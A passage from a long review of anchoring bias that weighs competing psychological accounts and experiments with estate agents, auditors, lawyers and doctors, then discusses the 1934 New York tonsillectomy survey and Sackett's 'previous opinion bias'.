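Strack and Mussweiler's account also predicts that people will take longer to make an estimate after an absurd anchor than after a plausible one. People can reject an absurd anchor, such as 25,000 miles for the Mississippi, by knowing that no river is that long, so they have no facts about the Mississippi ready when they estimate its length. Strack and Mussweiler found that people did take longer. They thought that people might still adjust from absurd anchors, and proposed selective accessibility for plausible ones, which would include most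 colleagues' diagnoses.

Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, tested a less obvious consequence. Someone estimating the average summer temperature will think of hot days anyway, so first comparing the annual average with a high number should add little, because it brings the same hot days to mind. A low number should still have an effect, because it makes people think of cold days they would otherwise have ignored. They found that this overlap did undermine the anchoring effect, a result that other accounts do not readily explain.

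Attempts to repeat one of the main findings in favour of selective accessibility have failed. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce a result from an earlier study by Mussweiler and Strack that they treated as a sign of selective accessibility. Four experiments did not produce it, and a fifth with a different method found no evidence for the process either.

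Röseler and colleagues regard selective accessibility as falsified, citing these failures and an experiment by Bahník in which anchors did not bring matching examples to mind. Harris and colleagues conclude more cautiously that some earlier tests of the account had a shaky theoretical basis, and they advise researchers to stop using them. Failing a test with a shaky basis is not decisive evidence against the account, so the failures remove some of its support without showing that anchors never affect what people recall.

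Another difficulty comes from judgements that need little memory. *Perceptual anchoring effects* reports that anchors also interfere when people estimate proportions they can see. People don't have to recall facts about the world to do this, so selective accessibility does not obviously explain it. The finding is a problem only for the view that all anchoring has the same cause.

### Scale distortion

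Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor changes what numbers mean to people, not what they believe about the thing they are estimating. After someone has considered 800 metres, 300 metres seems rather short. If they picture the Eiffel Tower as very tall, 300 now seems too small, so they give a higher estimate even though they still picture the same tower. Similarly, someone who calls one day "warm" in January and another "cool" in July may be describing the same temperature.

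This account predicts that the earlier number must be on the same scale as the estimate but need not concern the same thing. Frederick and Mochon tested this in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* Estimating a raccoon's weight in pounds changed people's later estimates of a giraffe's weight, but rating the raccoon's weight on a seven-point scale did not. If thinking of a light animal had caused the change, both ways of judging the raccoon should have produced it. In another of their experiments, an anchor changed people's estimates of a camera's price about as much whether they had first compared the anchor with the price of a GPS device or with the price of the camera.

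A distortion of this kind should be temporary, because the next number on the same scale would replace it. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, used this prediction to test the account. The 512 participants judged whether each of 13 objects, including the Eiffel Tower and a football field, was larger or smaller than a random number of metres between 1 and 1,000. A simulated slot machine gave them a new number for each object. After all 13 comparisons, they estimated the size of each object in the same order, so twelve other judgements in metres separated each anchor from its estimate.

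The anchors still had a strong effect. Estimates were about 234 metres higher after the highest possible anchor than after the lowest, or 23 per cent of the distance between the two anchors. The anchor for the previous object made a difference of only 18 metres, with an interval from −10 to 46. People's own estimate for the previous object had an effect of about 35 metres, which may only reflect a habit of giving similar answers in a row. If scale distortion were the main cause of anchoring, recent numbers should have had the largest effect.

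Bahník's result is hard, but not impossible, to reconcile with scale distortion. People might have recalled each anchor when they reached that object, or recalled an estimate they had formed during the comparison. They might also have used a separate scale for each object, though this seems unlikely because several of the objects were tall structures. Bahník also cites an earlier study by Mussweiler in which an anchor affected estimates a week later, long after a momentary distortion should have faded.

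Strack and Mussweiler's experiment on buildings is also hard for scale distortion to explain, because height and width are both in metres. Still, Bahník accepts that scale distortion explains cases like the raccoon and the giraffe well, while selective accessibility does not. The two accounts may explain different experiments.

### The anchor as a hint

According to *Anchoring Revisited*, people who take an anchor as a hint assume the experimenter is cooperative and would mention only a plausible number close to the right answer. They may be reasoning well from this mistaken assumption.

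This account predicts that an anchor will have more effect if it comes from someone who seems likely to know the answer, and none if people are sure that it is random. The evidence partly supports this. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, anchors that were less informative about the answer had smaller effects. But hints cannot explain everything, because Bahník's participants watched the slot machine produce each number and the numbers still influenced them.

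A hint can also work together with the other processes. *Anchoring effects in the assessment of papers* quotes a suggestion by Mussweiler and colleagues that several processes may determine which number people compare the answer with. They may choose a number because the experimenter mentioned it, because it comes to mind easily, or because they reached it by adjusting from an absurd one. Selective accessibility would then explain how the comparison changes the estimate.

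*Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* describes an experiment in which scientists rated papers after seeing citation counts or arbitrary access codes. According to its discussion, either insufficient adjustment or selective accessibility could explain why both numbers influenced the ratings, which shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

### The evidence from the meta-analysis

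*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, by Schley and Weingarten, brings together much of the research behind these disputes. It includes 2,601 effect sizes, sometimes several from one study. The average effect is 0.825 across the 1,280 that compare a high anchor with a low one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.765 to 0.884.

In the preprint, Schley and Weingarten reported that correcting for publication bias reduced this average only slightly. The published article cites several correction methods, including trim and fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the spread of results is symmetrical. All such methods depend on assumptions about which results are missing.

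The differences between studies are more useful for choosing among theories than the average is. Schley and Weingarten found weaker effects, or none, in the following cases:

- The anchor and the estimate concerned different dimensions. Selective accessibility predicts this, and so does the idea that people take anchors for hints.
- The anchor was random. This favours the hint explanation, since a random number should be just as good a starting point for adjustment.
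- People merely saw the number in passing. Selective accessibility predicts this too, because without a comparison nobody looks for facts that fit the number.
- People received money for accuracy or help in resisting the anchor. This fits the idea that adjustment takes effort.

Whether people could tell from the anchor which way to adjust also made a difference. Someone who knows that the answer is above the anchor can adjust with more confidence, so proponents of the adjustment explanation would expect less anchoring in that case.

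The 1,968-person experiment tested several of these differences together. It confirmed that anchors had less effect when they were less diagnostic or when people had help resisting them, and that more extreme anchors had larger effects. Information about direction and a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* concludes that this pattern best fits the adjustment account and a "noise" account. In the noise account, an anchor has more influence over people who are less certain of the answer, because a wider range of values seems plausible to them. The pattern fits selective accessibility less well, and it also counts against the view that anchors work like persuasive messages that change people's attitudes.

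Part of the support for adjustment is that distraction affects anchoring, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Röseler and colleagues that time pressure does not. Perhaps hurried people can work faster, while distracted people cannot easily get their attention back. But if people stop adjusting because it is tiring, paying them for accuracy should also have reduced anchoring, and in the large experiment it did not. Adjustment is currently only slightly better supported than the other older theory.

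A single theory of anchoring may be the wrong thing to look for. People may treat an informative number as a hint, adjust from an absurd one, and search their memories when they know something about the subject. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* is described in its subtitle as a "theoretical reintegration". Turner and Schley (2016) had earlier offered the Anchor Integration Model as a tool for describing how much an anchor influences people without having to settle why it does.

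### What each account predicts for a doctor

If doctors adjust too little from an anchor, a doctor who sees a colleague's diagnosis would first ask whether it is plausible, and would consider other diagnoses only if it is not. A wrong diagnosis that roughly fits the symptoms would then be more dangerous than an absurd one, and a distracted doctor would be more likely to accept it. The idea of gradual adjustment applies more naturally to probabilities, since nothing lies halfway between two diagnoses. A doctor who starts from a colleague's near-certainty might lower the probability of the disease too little after a negative test.

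In Lieder and colleagues' version, the doctor should also stop sooner when time is short and a mistake would do little harm. A doctor with a full waiting room might reasonably accept a colleague's diagnosis of a cold, but should look further before accepting that chest pain is harmless. Accepting the diagnosis would be an error only if the doctor misjudged the time needed to look further or the risk of being wrong.

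Selective accessibility predicts a biased search for findings. A doctor who reads a colleague's diagnosis of "pulmonary embolism" would think of the features of an embolism, ask about recent long flights, and remember the patient's breathlessness better than the findings that point to the heart. The doctor's belief would change, and the treatment could too. Researchers could test this by recording what doctors ask, examine and recall, as well as what they conclude. The account also suggests a remedy, making the doctor look for reasons why the colleague might be wrong.

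Doctors in the trial by Meyer and colleagues may have made the extra leg examinations because their search was biased, or simply because they took the colleague's opinion as useful evidence. A better test would give doctors a diagnosis they knew someone had drawn at random. If they still looked mainly for findings that fitted it, trust in a colleague could not be the reason.

Scale distortion predicts no change in what the doctor believes. A diagnosis in words should have no effect, because it contains no number. If the colleague had written "80 per cent likely", the doctor might give a higher percentage but would still treat the patient in the same way. Consistent with this, irrelevant numbers in an experiment by Brewer and colleagues changed doctors' probability estimates but not their choice of treatment. The same result could also come from a real change of belief that was too small to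 affect treatment. But scale distortion cannot explain why doctors in the heart attack trial named a different disease after hearing one suggested in words.

If doctors treat a colleague's diagnosis as a hint, they should follow it more closely when the colleague is experienced or has examined the patient, and ignore it when they know it is random. The family physician in the heart attack trial had spoken to the patient only by phone, so the hospital doctors had reason to give his opinion less weight, but not to ignore it.

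## Arbitrary numbers and professional estimates

Explanations of anchoring lead to different predictions about whether experts should resist it. If people adjust from the anchor until they reach a plausible value, experts should end up closer to the truth, because fewer values seem plausible to someone who knows the subject. But if an anchor works by bringing matching facts to mind, expertise may not help, because experts know more facts that could match. Researchers have tested estate agents, auditors, lawyers and doctors on tasks from their own work. Some of the anchors carried real information and others carried none, which affects what each experiment can show.

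### Estate agents and listing prices

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale reported the best-known test of professionals in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987). Estate agents and business students toured a house in Tucson, Arizona, read a packet of information about it and estimated its value. The packets were identical except for the seller's asking price.

In the first experiment, 21 agents and 48 students estimated the value of a house independently valued at $74,900. The agents' estimates averaged $67,811 among those who saw the lowest listing price, $65,900, and $75,190 among those who saw the highest, $83,900. That gives an anchoring index of 0.41, using averages instead of medians. The students' averages were $63,571 and $72,196, an index of 0.48. The listing price influenced the agents slightly less, but only about five agents saw each of the four prices, and groups this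 small can't show whether experience helped.

Another 47 agents valued a house worth about $135,000. Their average valuation was $114,204 when the listing price was $119,900, $126,772 when it was $129,900, $125,041 when it was $139,900 and $128,754 when it was $149,900. The index is 0.49, but nearly all of the rise came between the two lowest listing prices. Perhaps agents expect sellers to ask too much and so give high prices less weight, but suspect a fault in the house when the price is low.

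When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents what had mattered most to their valuation, only about one in ten put the listing price among the top three considerations. The students were more willing to admit its influence. The agents may not have noticed the effect, or may have felt that a professional should not admit to it. Either way, a professional's denial is poor evidence that a number had no influence.

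A listing price is an informative anchor because sellers usually set it with the help of an agent who has seen the house and knows what similar ones have sold for. Someone who knew nothing else about the house would be right to rely on it heavily. Northcraft and Neale's agents had toured the house, so they needed it less, but the seller might still have known something they had missed. The experiments therefore show that listing prices influence agents' valuations and that agents under-report this, but not that the agents shifted their valuations too far towards the listing price. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* later found an even larger index of 67 per cent among professional agents, but its experiment has the same limit.

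### Auditors

Joyce and Biddle (1981), in *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, used more arbitrary numbers. They asked one group of practising auditors whether serious fraud by executives occurred in more or fewer than 10 of every 1,000 companies audited by the largest firms. They asked a second group the same question about 200 in every 1,000. The auditors then gave their own estimates, which averaged 16.5 per 1,000 in the first group and 43.1 in the second. The second average is more than twice the first, but the anchoring index is only 0.14 because the anchors were so far apart.

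In Joyce and Biddle's other experiments, auditors judging more typical audit problems often departed from probability theory, but not always in the direction that anchoring would produce.

William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker found results consistent with anchoring in two tasks closer to ordinary audit work. In the first task, auditors reviewed a client's accounts for figures that looked wrong. The recorded figures are informative anchors because most are roughly right, but the auditor's job is to find the ones that aren't. Kinney and Uecker therefore stressed that auditors should form their own expectation before looking at the client's figure. In the second task, auditors drew conclusions from a sample of transactions, and Kinney and Uecker offered a procedure that reduced anchoring. The American accountants' institute used these results in developing its standard on audit sampling.

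More information can also reduce anchoring. Presutti (1995), in *Anchor and adjustment heuristic effect on audit judgement*, asked practitioners from public accounting and a government audit service to estimate an overall error rate. Adding the previous year's information seemed to weaken the anchor, because it made the practitioners less confident that the sample's error rate was an acceptable estimate of the overall rate.

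Training or experience may give professionals an anchor that novices lack. Morris (1993), in *Analysis of Auditors' Perceptions and Over-reliance on Negative Information*, reports that auditors started from a negative expectation of their own and relied too heavily on negative information, while students had no such expectation and did not anchor. The auditors' starting point was not necessarily a mistake, since they may have good reason to expect trouble.

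### Lawyers and loaded dice

A prosecutor's sentencing demand is informative too, because it comes from a trained lawyer who has studied the case. A judge who moves towards it may be behaving sensibly. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reviews several attempts to remove this information. In one of them, a computer science student played the prosecutor. *Anchoring effect* (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack) reports that judges who considered the student's demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months.

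In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) used sentencing demands that the participants knew to be random. In one experiment, 39 practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, along with the relevant parts of the penal code. They then saw a prosecutor's demand, clearly labelled as random, for either three or nine months on probation. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then decided the sentence themselves. Those who had seen the higher demand gave longer sentences.

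Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the next experiment participants produced it themselves. Fifty-two junior lawyers with some courtroom experience threw dice and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The experimenters had loaded the dice so that they always gave a three or a nine. Although 79 per cent of the lawyers said the number was irrelevant to their decision, the higher number again led to longer sentences. A popular account on interest.co.nz gives the averages as 8 months for a nine and 5 months for a three, which makes the index 0.5. Like many retellings, it wrongly describes the lawyers as judges.

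The dice had no connection with the crime, so any movement towards the number rolled was an error, as with the wheel of fortune. The experiments on house prices could not show that movement towards a listing price was an error.

The lawyers were sentencing an imaginary thief, however, and the dice determined the sentence an imaginary prosecutor demanded. Some may have accepted the demand as part of the story and given it the weight they would give a real one. That would explain why about a fifth of the lawyers did not call it irrelevant. Writing the number down as a case number instead of a demand would have been a cleaner test.

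The experiments were also small. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) calculate a Cohen's *d* of 0.80 for the dice experiment, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from 0.2 to 1.4. For the experiment with 39 judges and prosecutors, *d* was 0.71, and the interval only just excludes zero. Another experiment, from the same paper as these two, had 42 participants and used a number supplied by a journalist. Its interval was similarly wide. Small studies that only just reach statistical significance tend to overstate effects.

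There seems to be no published direct replication of the dice experiment. One would be valuable because the original effect was unusually strong for a random anchor. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that random numbers generally have weak effects or none. The dice experiment is good evidence that legal training does not make people immune to an irrelevant number, but weak evidence of how large the effect is.

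Englich also describes a study in which a spectator shouted either "Give him five years" or "Set him free". Bystranowski and colleagues calculate a *d* of 0.92 for one of its comparisons and 0.16 for another, so the effect was inconsistent even within the same courtroom scenario.

### Legal professionals compared with lay people

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 93 effect sizes from 29 studies of legal decisions. The participants were 6,372 lay people and 2,177 legal professionals (including 244 law students). Some studies compared a high anchor with a low one, and others compared an anchor with none. The two designs need separate averages because high and low anchors pull in opposite directions, which makes the difference larger in the first design.

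| Comparison | Lay people, Cohen's *d* | Legal professionals, Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor or no anchor | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| High or low anchor | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Professionals anchored less than lay people in both designs, but neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison is also indirect, because few of the studies tested both groups on the same case. Civil cases produced somewhat larger effects than criminal ones, so the gap might reflect the task if lay people more often decided damages and professionals more often decided prison terms.

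These averages are probably too high. When Bystranowski and colleagues corrected for studies that seemed to be missing, the overall *d* fell by about a third, from 0.58 to 0.40 when an anchor was compared with no anchor, and from 0.91 to 0.62 when a high anchor was compared with a low one.

Results can also vary widely within the same profession. In a study of international arbitrators, one experiment with 98 participants produced an effect of *d* = 1.75, while another, which compared anchors with no anchor, produced effects of only 0.16 to 0.18. If experience gave general protection against anchoring, it should have helped in both.

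In studies comparing a high anchor with a low one, irrelevant anchors had a smaller average effect (0.72) than numbers put forward by one of the parties (1.08), although this difference could be due to chance. It makes sense for lawyers to give more weight to a number that might mean something, but they gave irrelevant ones too much weight as well.

Experience might increase confidence more than accuracy. In Englich's experiments, experienced judges moved as far towards the anchor as junior lawyers did, but felt much more certain of their decisions. A court would therefore be wrong to treat a judge's confidence as a sign that the anchor had no influence.

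### Doctors and the chance of a pulmonary embolism

Brewer and colleagues applied the standard anchoring procedure to medicine. They posted a questionnaire to 461 family doctors in Iowa, and 191 returned it. It described a 32-year-old woman with a cough, a low fever and chest pain when breathing. She was obese and short of breath and had a fast pulse, but her legs were not swollen and her chest X-ray was nearly normal. The researchers chose some findings to suggest a pulmonary embolism and others to count against it.

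Half the doctors judged whether the chance of an embolism was greater or less than 1 per cent, and half whether it was greater or less than 90 per cent. They then gave their own estimates. The averages were 23 per cent after the low anchor and 53 per cent after the high one, which gives an anchoring index of 0.34. Both groups had read the same description, so the different anchors caused the 30-point difference.

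This was not quite as clean a test as the dice, because Brewer and colleagues did not tell the doctors that the anchors had been chosen without regard to the patient. The result shows that a number with no basis can change doctors' estimates a lot, but a doctor who read "90 per cent" in a medical questionnaire might have taken it as a hint that the case was serious.

Brewer and colleagues also tested whether making doctors answer for their judgements would reduce anchoring. Some doctors read that a patient advocacy group would review their answers and might contact them, and they had to justify their decisions in writing. Their average estimates were 21 per cent after the low anchor and 54 per cent after the high one, almost the same as those of the other doctors. About half as many doctors responded under this scrutiny as without it, but those who did were similar to the others in age, experience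 and gender.

The doctors then chose from a list of next steps that included waiting, ordering a scan, admitting the patient and giving drugs to prevent clotting. Brewer and colleagues scored each doctor's most aggressive choice from 1 for waiting to 3 for treatment or admission. The anchor made no difference to this score. Its standardised effect, which can be read like a correlation, was −0.01.

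This is surprising, because doctors who gave higher estimates did choose more aggressive treatment. The anchor's effect on estimates was 0.51 and the relation between estimates and treatment was 0.33. If a doctor's estimate affected treatment equally however it arose, the anchor should have had an effect on treatment of about

0.51 × 0.33 ≈ 0.17

With 174 doctors in the analysis, the 95 per cent interval around the observed effect is roughly −0.16 to 0.14. This just excludes 0.17, so chance alone probably does not explain the missing effect.

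Brewer and colleagues think scale distortion was partly responsible. They cite the finding that, among doctors who gave similar estimates, those who had seen the low anchor chose more aggressive treatment, with an average score of 2.34 against 2.07. The journal's editor suggested another explanation, that anxious doctors might both estimate higher risks and treat more aggressively. Temperament would then partly explain the link between estimates and treatment, and changing an estimate would not be expected to change the treatment.

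The options available to doctors may matter as much as the psychology of anchoring. For a possible pulmonary embolism, a scan is a reasonable next step whether the chance is 23 or 53 per cent, and 112 of the 174 doctors chose tests as their most aggressive step. An anchor can change a decision only if it pushes the estimate past the point where another action becomes better. An anchor that lowered doctors' estimates from 20 per cent to 1 per cent might have led them to skip the scan. The experiment therefore does not show that treatment choices are generally unaffected by anchoring.

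A biased estimate can also do harm when the doctor shares it. Brewer and colleagues point out that a patient who is told the estimate may act on it. If the doctor writes "50 per cent" in a referral letter, the next doctor cannot know that an irrelevant question influenced the figure.

Brewer and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with people who had HIV, which gives a rough comparison with non-professionals. Participants imagined that a condom had broken during sex and judged the chance that their partner would become infected. The 81 people in the analysis gave average estimates of 43 per cent after an anchor of 1 per cent and 64 per cent after one of 90 per cent. Their treatment recommendations did not differ between the two anchors either. The doctors' estimates shifted further than the patients', but the doctors were judging a different case, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that the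 patients' answers varied more for other reasons.

### Considering the opposite

Telling people to resist an anchor often does little. Brewer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people still anchored after being offered a $50 prize for accuracy, and even after being warned whether the anchor would make their estimates too high or too low. Such a warning does not tell people how much to adjust their estimates.

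In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tested whether making people think of reasons against an anchor reduces its effect, as selective accessibility suggests. An experimenter took a ten-year-old car to 60 German mechanics and car dealers and asked them what it was worth. The experimenter suggested either 2,800 or 5,000 marks and asked whether the car was worth more or less.

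Experts who only gave their own estimate valued the car at an average of 2,520 marks after the low suggestion and 3,563 after the high one. The rest first heard that a friend of the experimenter thought the suggested price was too low, or too high, and had to give reasons against that price. They gave average estimates of 2,783 marks after the low suggestion and 3,130 after the high one. The anchoring index fell from 0.47 to 0.16, so the remedy removed about two-thirds of the effect.

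The experts were valuing a real car in their own workplace, so this test is more realistic than most. The result also fits the finding in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* that help in resisting an anchor reduces its effect. However, the experts who considered the opposite also heard the friend's opinion that 5,000 marks was too much, which is itself a reason to go lower, even for an expert who thinks of no arguments. It would have been better to give every expert the friend's opinion and ask only half of them for reasons.

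Looking only for reasons against an anchor can also make an estimate less accurate if the anchor is informative. A customer's price might reflect knowledge of the car's history, and a prosecutor's demand usually reflects knowledge of the case. In the experiment, the experts' valuations became less dependent on the suggested price, which is an improvement only if they had been relying on it too much.

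Jeffrey Rachlinski, Andrew Wistrich and Chris Guthrie, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, recommend well-designed sentencing guidelines as another way to limit the influence of irrelevant anchors. Guidelines can rule out extreme sentences, but they do not stop judges from anchoring within the permitted range. Bystranowski and colleagues still found a substantial anchoring effect in studies that set limits on the answer.

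### Whether expertise shrinks the effect

The professionals' anchoring indexes are similar to the 0.36 from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune.

| Professionals | Task | Could the anchor be informative? | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents | Value of a house | Yes | 0.41 and 0.49 |
| Auditors | Frequency of fraud | Only as a supposed hint | 0.14 |
| Judges | Sentence, after a student's demand | Very little | About 0.35 |
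| Junior lawyers | Sentence, after throwing dice | No | 0.5 |
| Family doctors | Chance of an embolism | Only as a supposed hint | 0.34 |
| Car dealers and mechanics | Value of a car | Yes | 0.47 |

These figures use averages instead of medians, and the index tends to be lower when the anchors are extreme, so the differences between professions mean little. But anchors influenced every group of professionals in these experiments.

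Comparisons between experts and novices are less consistent. Orr and Guthrie's *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation* found somewhat less anchoring among experienced negotiators, but the difference, like the small gap among lawyers, was not statistically significant. A smaller meta-analysis of 84 effect sizes found more anchoring among people with relevant knowledge.

Part of the disagreement may come from equating knowledge with professional experience. People who felt they knew more anchored less in the 1,968-person metastudy. But *What have I just done?* cites an experiment in which knowing about German cars, which doesn't mean knowing the price of a particular one, did not reduce anchoring in estimates of their prices.

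Expertise should therefore help most when it gives people the answer or a narrow range around it, and least when competent professionals disagree. An agent who has just sold three identical flats should be hard to mislead about the price of a fourth. But judges in Englich's studies who read the same rape case reached decisions ranging from acquittal to five and a half years in prison, and Brewer and colleagues wrote their case to be ambiguous. The experiments may exaggerate how much anchoring occurs in routine work, but patients tend to seek second opinions about non-routine cases.

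## Sackett, clinical epidemiology and the study of physicians' errors

Doctors can disagree about the same case as widely as the judges in Englich's studies did. They have measured their disagreements since at least the 1930s, long before psychologists studied anchoring. Some came to worry about how one doctor's conclusion affects the next doctor's, and in 1979 David Sackett, an epidemiologist in Canada, named this influence "previous opinion bias". The psychology of heuristics reached medicine separately, at about the same time.

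### The New York tonsillectomy survey

In the early twentieth century, many doctors believed that a local infection could cause disease anywhere in the body. They removed children's tonsils for complaints such as rheumatism, loss of appetite and bed-wetting, according to *The impact of new evidence on regional variation in paediatric tonsillectomy* (van Munster, Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues, 2021). The best-known study of how doctors chose these children is in *Physical defects* (1934), the American Child Health Association's survey of New York schoolchildren, which the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company paid for.

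Of 1,000 eleven-year-olds, 611 had already had their tonsils removed. School doctors examined the other 389 and recommended surgery for 174. A second group of doctors then examined the children the first group had judged healthy, and a third group examined those the second had judged healthy. Universität Hamburg's *"Ärztliche Kunst" oder Evidenz-basierte Entscheidungen* has a table of the counts, which come from a 1945 article by the paediatrician Harry Bakwin. The table's last column shows what the counts would have been if the doctors had picked 45 per cent of the children at random each time.

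| Examination | Children examined | Surgery recommended | Share | Expected from random picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 389 | 174 | 45% | 175 |
| Second | 215 | 99 | 46% | 96 |
| Third | 116 | 51 | 44% | 53 |

Only 65 children got through all three examinations. Random picking would have left the same number:

389 × 0.55³ ≈ 65

Safer Healthcare Ireland (2011), a blog, quotes a passage from John Wennberg's book *Tracking Medicine* that gives the second share as 40 per cent. This must be a slip, because it would have left about 72 children at the end, but Wennberg also reports 65.

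If the doctors had judged the tonsils consistently, the first group would have found most of the bad ones, and the later groups would have recommended surgery for a smaller share of the children they examined. Instead, the share hardly changed. The third round included only 116 children, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 35 to 53 per cent, so there may have been a modest decline, but one much smaller than consistent judgements would have produced.

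The doctors may have chosen at random, or they may have compared the children with one another and recommended surgery for the worse half. In the second case, even doctors who ranked tonsils perfectly would have produced these figures, because every group has a worse half. The association could have checked by mixing some of the 174 children from the first round into the second group. Doctors choosing at random would have picked about 45 per cent of them, while doctors making comparisons would have picked nearly all. Either way, the doctors had no fixed standard, and a child's chance of surgery depended heavily on how many doctors examined them.

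Bakwin used the survey to attack the whole practice of removing tonsils. Time's *Doctor, Spare the Scalpel* reports that he thought most of these operations useless and blamed them for cases of pneumonia and polio, and for 80 deaths a year from anaesthetic overdoses. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence* quotes him calling the survey a "convincing demonstration of the absurdity of indiscriminate tonsillectomy".

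### Why the survey does not show anchoring

According to Universität Hamburg, the doctors did not know the results of the earlier examinations, so they could not have anchored on them. If they had known that a colleague had found a child's tonsils healthy, and had leaned towards that opinion, the share recommended for surgery should have dropped in the second round and again in the third.

Something else might have influenced the doctors, such as a general belief that about half of all children need the operation. That belief would explain the steady share rather well and could count as an anchor in the broad sense. The survey cannot test this idea, though, because nobody varied what the doctors believed.

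Unreliability also makes doctors appear to agree less, while anchoring makes them appear to agree more. The association discovered the problem because doctors who worked independently contradicted one another. If the second group had seen the first group's verdicts and followed them, the two groups would have agreed on nearly every child, and their judgement would have looked excellent. Agreement between a first and a second opinion is therefore good evidence only if the second doctor did not know the first one's conclusion or did not rely on it.

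In the survey, the association re-examined only the children whom doctors had passed as healthy, so each round could only add to the number of operations recommended. Over all the rounds, doctors recommended surgery for 324 of the 389 children, or 83 per cent, although no group recommended it for even half of those it saw. Seeking second opinions only on children due for surgery would have reduced the number of operations. When judgements are this unreliable, the rule for deciding who gets a second opinion can affect the outcome more than the opinions themselves.

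Later research showed that the problem was not limited to New York or to tonsils. In 1938, J. Alison Glover reported large differences in tonsillectomy rates between English children who lived in similar neighbourhoods and had similar illnesses, and attributed them to medical opinion. Van Munster and colleagues reviewed 21 articles on such differences and found no evidence that clearer criteria for surgery had reduced them. In one international comparison, rates for 1998 ranged from 19 operations per 10,000 children in Canada to 118 in Northern Ireland. Regional rates are weaker evidence of unreliable judgement than the survey, because they also depend on access to care and the cost of treatment.

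X-rays allow a stricter test, since several doctors can look at the same image. In 1947, Carl Birkelo and colleagues published a comparison of different methods of X-raying chests for tuberculosis. The differences between the doctors reading the films were larger than the differences between the methods. Doctors also contradicted their own earlier readings when they saw the same films again, which differing standards among doctors cannot explain.

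### Sackett's catalogue

Studies like these belong to what became clinical epidemiology, which applies the statistical methods used on populations to doctors' decisions about patients. David Sackett did much to establish the field. In his *Interview in 2014-2015*, he describes himself as the first holder of the chair of clinical epidemiology and biostatistics at McMaster University in Ontario.

Sackett's *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979), which began as a symposium talk, is mainly about case-control studies. In these, researchers compare people who have a disease with people who don't, and look back for differences in what they were exposed to. These studies are quick and cheap, and Sackett worried that their popularity was growing faster than their quality. The article discusses nine biases in detail and concludes that case-control studies are open to more of them than studies that follow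 people forward in time.

Previous opinion bias appears only in the appendix, not among the nine. The appendix is a "first draft" of a catalogue that a graduate student, JoAnne Chiavetta, had started. It lists 56 biases by the stage of research at which they occur, from reading the literature to interpreting the results. Sackett defines previous opinion bias in one sentence, writing that a clinician's knowledge of the tactics and results of an earlier diagnostic process may affect the tactics and results of a later one on the same patient. His only evidence is "multiple personal experiences with referred hypertensive patients".

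He doesn't describe these experiences. Specialists might have accepted a mistaken diagnosis of high blood pressure, or skipped the search for an underlying cause because they assumed someone had already done it. They might also have distrusted the referring doctor and repeated everything. All of these would fit the definition, which doesn't specify a direction. Anchoring is narrower because it means only a shift towards the earlier opinion.

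The word "tactics" makes the definition broader still. A specialist who skips a kidney test because a recent one was normal has let an earlier process change the tactics of a later one, but this is ordinary good practice. Adapting a general definition from Edmond Murphy's *The Logic of Medicine*, Sackett defines bias as a process that tends to produce results that differ systematically from the truth. By that standard, the influence of an earlier opinion is a bias only if it makes the later diagnosis worse on average. In the entry, Sackett describes the influence without stating whether it has that effect.

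Sackett placed the entry among biases in selecting people for a study, not among errors of measurement. This makes sense if his concern was research. Suppose a family doctor wrongly diagnoses a man with hypertension and a specialist accepts the diagnosis. The man may then join a study as a case of hypertension, which makes any comparison with healthy people less accurate. The article was not about the harm to the man himself, who may take drugs he does not need.

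The article's 27 references do not include Tversky and Kahneman, whose paper in *Science* had appeared five years earlier, and its appendix does not mention them. Sackett took one term from psychology, "cognitive dissonance bias", for a belief that grows stronger despite contrary evidence. But he seems to have arrived at previous opinion bias through his clinical work, and his article is not evidence that the results of anchoring experiments apply to doctors.

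### Neighbouring biases

Three other entries in the catalogue also describe how something a clinician or researcher already knows can affect what they find.

| Bias | What the person already knows or expects | What it may affect | Evidence Sackett cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous opinion | The tests and conclusions of an earlier diagnosis | A later diagnosis of the same patient | Personal experience |
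| Diagnostic suspicion | The patient's exposure to a possible cause | How hard a doctor looks for the disease, and whether they find it | A study of rubber workers |
| Exposure suspicion | The patient's disease | How hard someone looks for a cause, and whether they find it | Studies of thyroid cancer in children |
| Expectation | What an observation is likely to show | What the observer records | A study of fetal heart rates |

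Diagnostic suspicion bias can arise without an earlier opinion. A doctor who knows that a man worked in a rubber factory, and that rubber workers have a higher risk of bladder cancer, may search for the cancer more thoroughly than in an office worker. Fox and White had examined whether this awareness distorted the statistics by leaving cancers in other workers undetected. Sackett cites their study to illustrate the possibility, without reporting that they confirmed it. The extra suspicion may be reasonable for the individual patient, since the exposure raises the prior probability of disease. It becomes a problem when researchers compare the two groups of workers and mistake the effect of more thorough searching for a higher rate of disease.

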